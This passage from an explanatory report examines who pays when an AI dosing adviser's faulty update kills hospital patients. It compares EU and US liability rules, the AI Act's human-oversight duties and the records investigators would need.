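A directive generally binds governments, which must turn it into national law before people can use it against a private company. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The German rules cover apps, other software and AI from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

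Austria is late in implementing the directive. Public consultation on its draft ended on November 12, and the government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until Austria acts, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A patient disadvantaged by the delay might have a claim against the state.

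The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), the Commission's Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that its fines can punish companies without compensating victims.

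The withdrawn proposal would have changed little for advisory AI. One of its recitals excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act, so proving causation is no harder than it would be without AI. The trials with doctors suggest otherwise, because it is hard to know what a particular doctor would have decided without the advice.

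### Negligence, strict liability or a shield for developers

Suppose the same hospital is in the United States and the families' losses are $6 million. State law would mostly determine who pays, and several competing proposals would change it.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One of his reasons is that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. If an AI adviser saves 100 patients and kills 12, a strictly liable company pays for the 12 deaths even if it was careful, but may earn little from saving the 100, so it might withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

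Suppose a $200,000 test would cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 10% to 1%. The test would reduce expected losses by $540,000 (9% of $6 million), so skipping it would be careless. A company would have good reason to run the test whether the rule was negligence or strict liability. If the test cost $700,000, skipping it could be reasonable. The families would then get nothing from the vendor after a disaster under negligence, but $6 million under strict liability.

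This comparison assumes that a court can find out what tests were available and what they would have shown. Ramakrishnan would reduce this problem by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A systematic overdose might qualify as such a failure. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their findings can be used against them, so he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their safety work in advance.

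In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable for catastrophic harm the model caused. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so a doctor's approval, for example, would not protect the developer.

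Twelve deaths would not meet the bill's threshold, which is 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. But the bill adds up the deaths from all of one developer's models over twelve months, which avoids the problem with California's "single incident" rule. If the same update killed twelve patients at each of ten hospitals, the 120 deaths would meet the threshold and the developer would owe $60 million. For a company with a billion users, separate mistakes could also add up to 100 deaths in a year, so the bill could cover much more than single disasters.

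The bill also excludes models designed and deployed only for one well-defined task. The vendor's adviser only recommends doses, but the model underneath it can do many things. The families would want the court to decide whether the exclusion applies by examining the underlying model, while that model's developer would want it to examine the adviser.

Under the bill, the vendor and the hospital would owe nothing, although they could still be liable under other laws. The developer could not use a contract to make them cover its costs. It would therefore have a strong reason to test medical uses or refuse to allow them. But the hospital would have less reason to check the doses if the families sued only the developer. In the economic model by De Chiara and colleagues, an expert likewise stops checking once the AI firm bears the liability.

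Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed nearly the opposite in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which she introduced in June 2025. The bill would shield an AI developer from civil lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish specified information about the model and describe its known limitations and failures. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

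The case for this shield resembles the case for the learned intermediary doctrine. A doctor knows the patient, has a license and insurance, and can reject the advice. Lummis's condition also fits De Chiara and colleagues' finding that making the expert liable works well if everyone can observe the AI's accuracy.

But on the Friday of the update, a list of *known* failures would not have included the kidney problem. If the doctors were careless, they or the hospital would pay the $6 million. If the doctors reasonably trusted the adviser, the families would bear the loss, even if the vendor had carelessly skipped the test. The vendor would then have little reason to run the test, apart from its reputation and the risk that a court would call the omission reckless.

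| Rule | Who pays for the twelve deaths | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The vendor, in full, though it may recover some from others | Vendors test updates and fix defects |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, or nobody | Companies take the precautions a court could expect |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Existing law decides; the model's developer pays if deaths reach 100 in a year | Developers restrict dangerous uses |
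| RISE Act | The doctors or hospital if careless, otherwise nobody | Developers disclose known limits and professionals check |

The EU's rule suits the hospital example best, because the vendor could have tested the update before any patient received a dose. The hospital still has reason to check, since the vendor or the families may sue it under national law. The rule's main drawback is that vendors may raise prices or keep useful products off the market. No court has yet applied the directive to an AI adviser, so the size of this drawback is unknown.

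### When the law requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent such deaths by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their recommendations. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

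These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to the same dates as the duty to report serious incidents. A dam adviser would probably have to comply from December 2, 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the later date, August 2, 2028, applies to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. That date could still change for them, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the AI Act's list of such products.

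Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an AI adviser from 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to the system.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people often can't provide the oversight expected of them. It also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt, and shift responsibility from institutions and vendors to the person doing the checking. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes that person's position.

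The evidence supports Green's first point. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled doctors despite their training in AI, so asking overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias seems unlikely to help much. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination still usually outperformed people alone, so adding AI could be an improvement.

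Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures are due to bad working conditions, not to oversight itself. Competence helps, as when the cardiologists in one trial caught most of the AI's hallucinations. But even experts need time, and the AI Act sets no minimum review time. A pharmacist who has to review 400 doses in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do only 120 and has to sign off on the other 280 without one.

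The pharmacist also needs the authority to refuse. A formal right to disagree would have done little for the naviHealth staff, who reportedly risked discipline for departing from the algorithm. A hospital could let the pharmacist block a dose without a manager's approval and protect her from penalties for the delay.

The best reply is to test the people and the AI together, which Article 14 doesn't require. The hospital could mix 50 wrong doses into a set of realistic practice cases and count how many the pharmacist catches at her normal pace. Catching 45 would give the hospital some basis for relying on her, but if she catches only 20, her approval is a poor safeguard, whatever her training.

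Green accepts much of this reply. He proposes that a government agency should have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before using it. It is harder to decide what to do if the test fails. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI alone is wrong in 4% of cases, doctors alone in 10%, and doctors using the AI in 6%. Banning the AI would increase errors, while removing the doctors would leave patients with nobody to question about a decision. The hospital might do best to keep the AI and have doctors focus on the kinds of cases where tests show they improve on it.

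The Product Liability Directive eases part of the problem Green describes, because an overseer's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the victims. The hospital can still dismiss the overseer, and a prosecutor can still charge her. Once Article 14 applies, it may also help victims in court, because a court could presume that an AI adviser was defective if its design broke this mandatory safety rule by making effective oversight impossible.

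### The records an investigator would need

An investigator would need records from both the vendor and the hospital to work out why the twelve patients died. Few laws explicitly require those records.

| Record | What it would help to show | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the patient was treated before or after the update | The AI Act requires technical documentation of versions, but doesn't explicitly require a version number on each recommendation |
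| Input | Whether the adviser received the kidney test results | The AI Act explicitly requires this only for certain biometric systems |
| Output shown | What the doctor actually read | No explicit rule |
| Stated confidence | Whether the doctor had a reason to doubt it | No explicit rule |
| Time spent reviewing | Whether approval involved a real check | No explicit rule |
| Rate of overrides | How often doctors rejected the advice | No explicit rule |
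| Reliability claims seen | Whether relying on the adviser was reasonable | The AI Act requires accuracy figures in the instructions, but no record of what each user saw |

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, in enough detail to trace how they worked. A regulator might read this to include an AI medical adviser's inputs and outputs. But providers and users generally have to keep the logs for only six months, while the directive gives victims three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The logs could be gone before a family finds out that an AI was involved. German doctors must keep patient files for ten years, but a file might show the dose the doctor prescribed without the one the AI recommended.

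The Product Liability Directive gives vendors a reason to keep records, though it doesn't require anyone to. Under the recitals, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging that the law requires. A vendor also needs good logs to prove that a doctor had made up her mind before seeing the AI's advice. Records of review times and overrides are more likely to be at the hospital, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Families who sue only the vendor may therefore have trouble getting those records.

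The European Union's AI Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to preserve data, but only for the systems it supervises. According to White & Case, these include certain systems from companies that also make the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Google's AI Overviews could be covered, but a dosing adviser from a separate vendor probably would not be.

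American law has similar gaps. The state laws on frontier models require incident reports but not records of how each user responded to advice. The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't require logging, and the RISE Act concerns what developers disclose before anyone relies on the product. Courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but that doesn't help if nobody recorded the evidence.

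A low override rate, like the clinicians' low edit rate in the Pieces case, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong. If 5% of its recommendations were wrong and doctors overrode only 1% of all recommendations, they caught at most one error in five.

Reliability claims may be the easiest evidence to lose, because a vendor can change its website in minutes. The hospital should keep dated copies of the brochure, the contract and the training slides, and note which staff received them. Without these records, the doctors may remember being told that the adviser was 99% accurate but be unable to prove who said it or which patients the figure covered.
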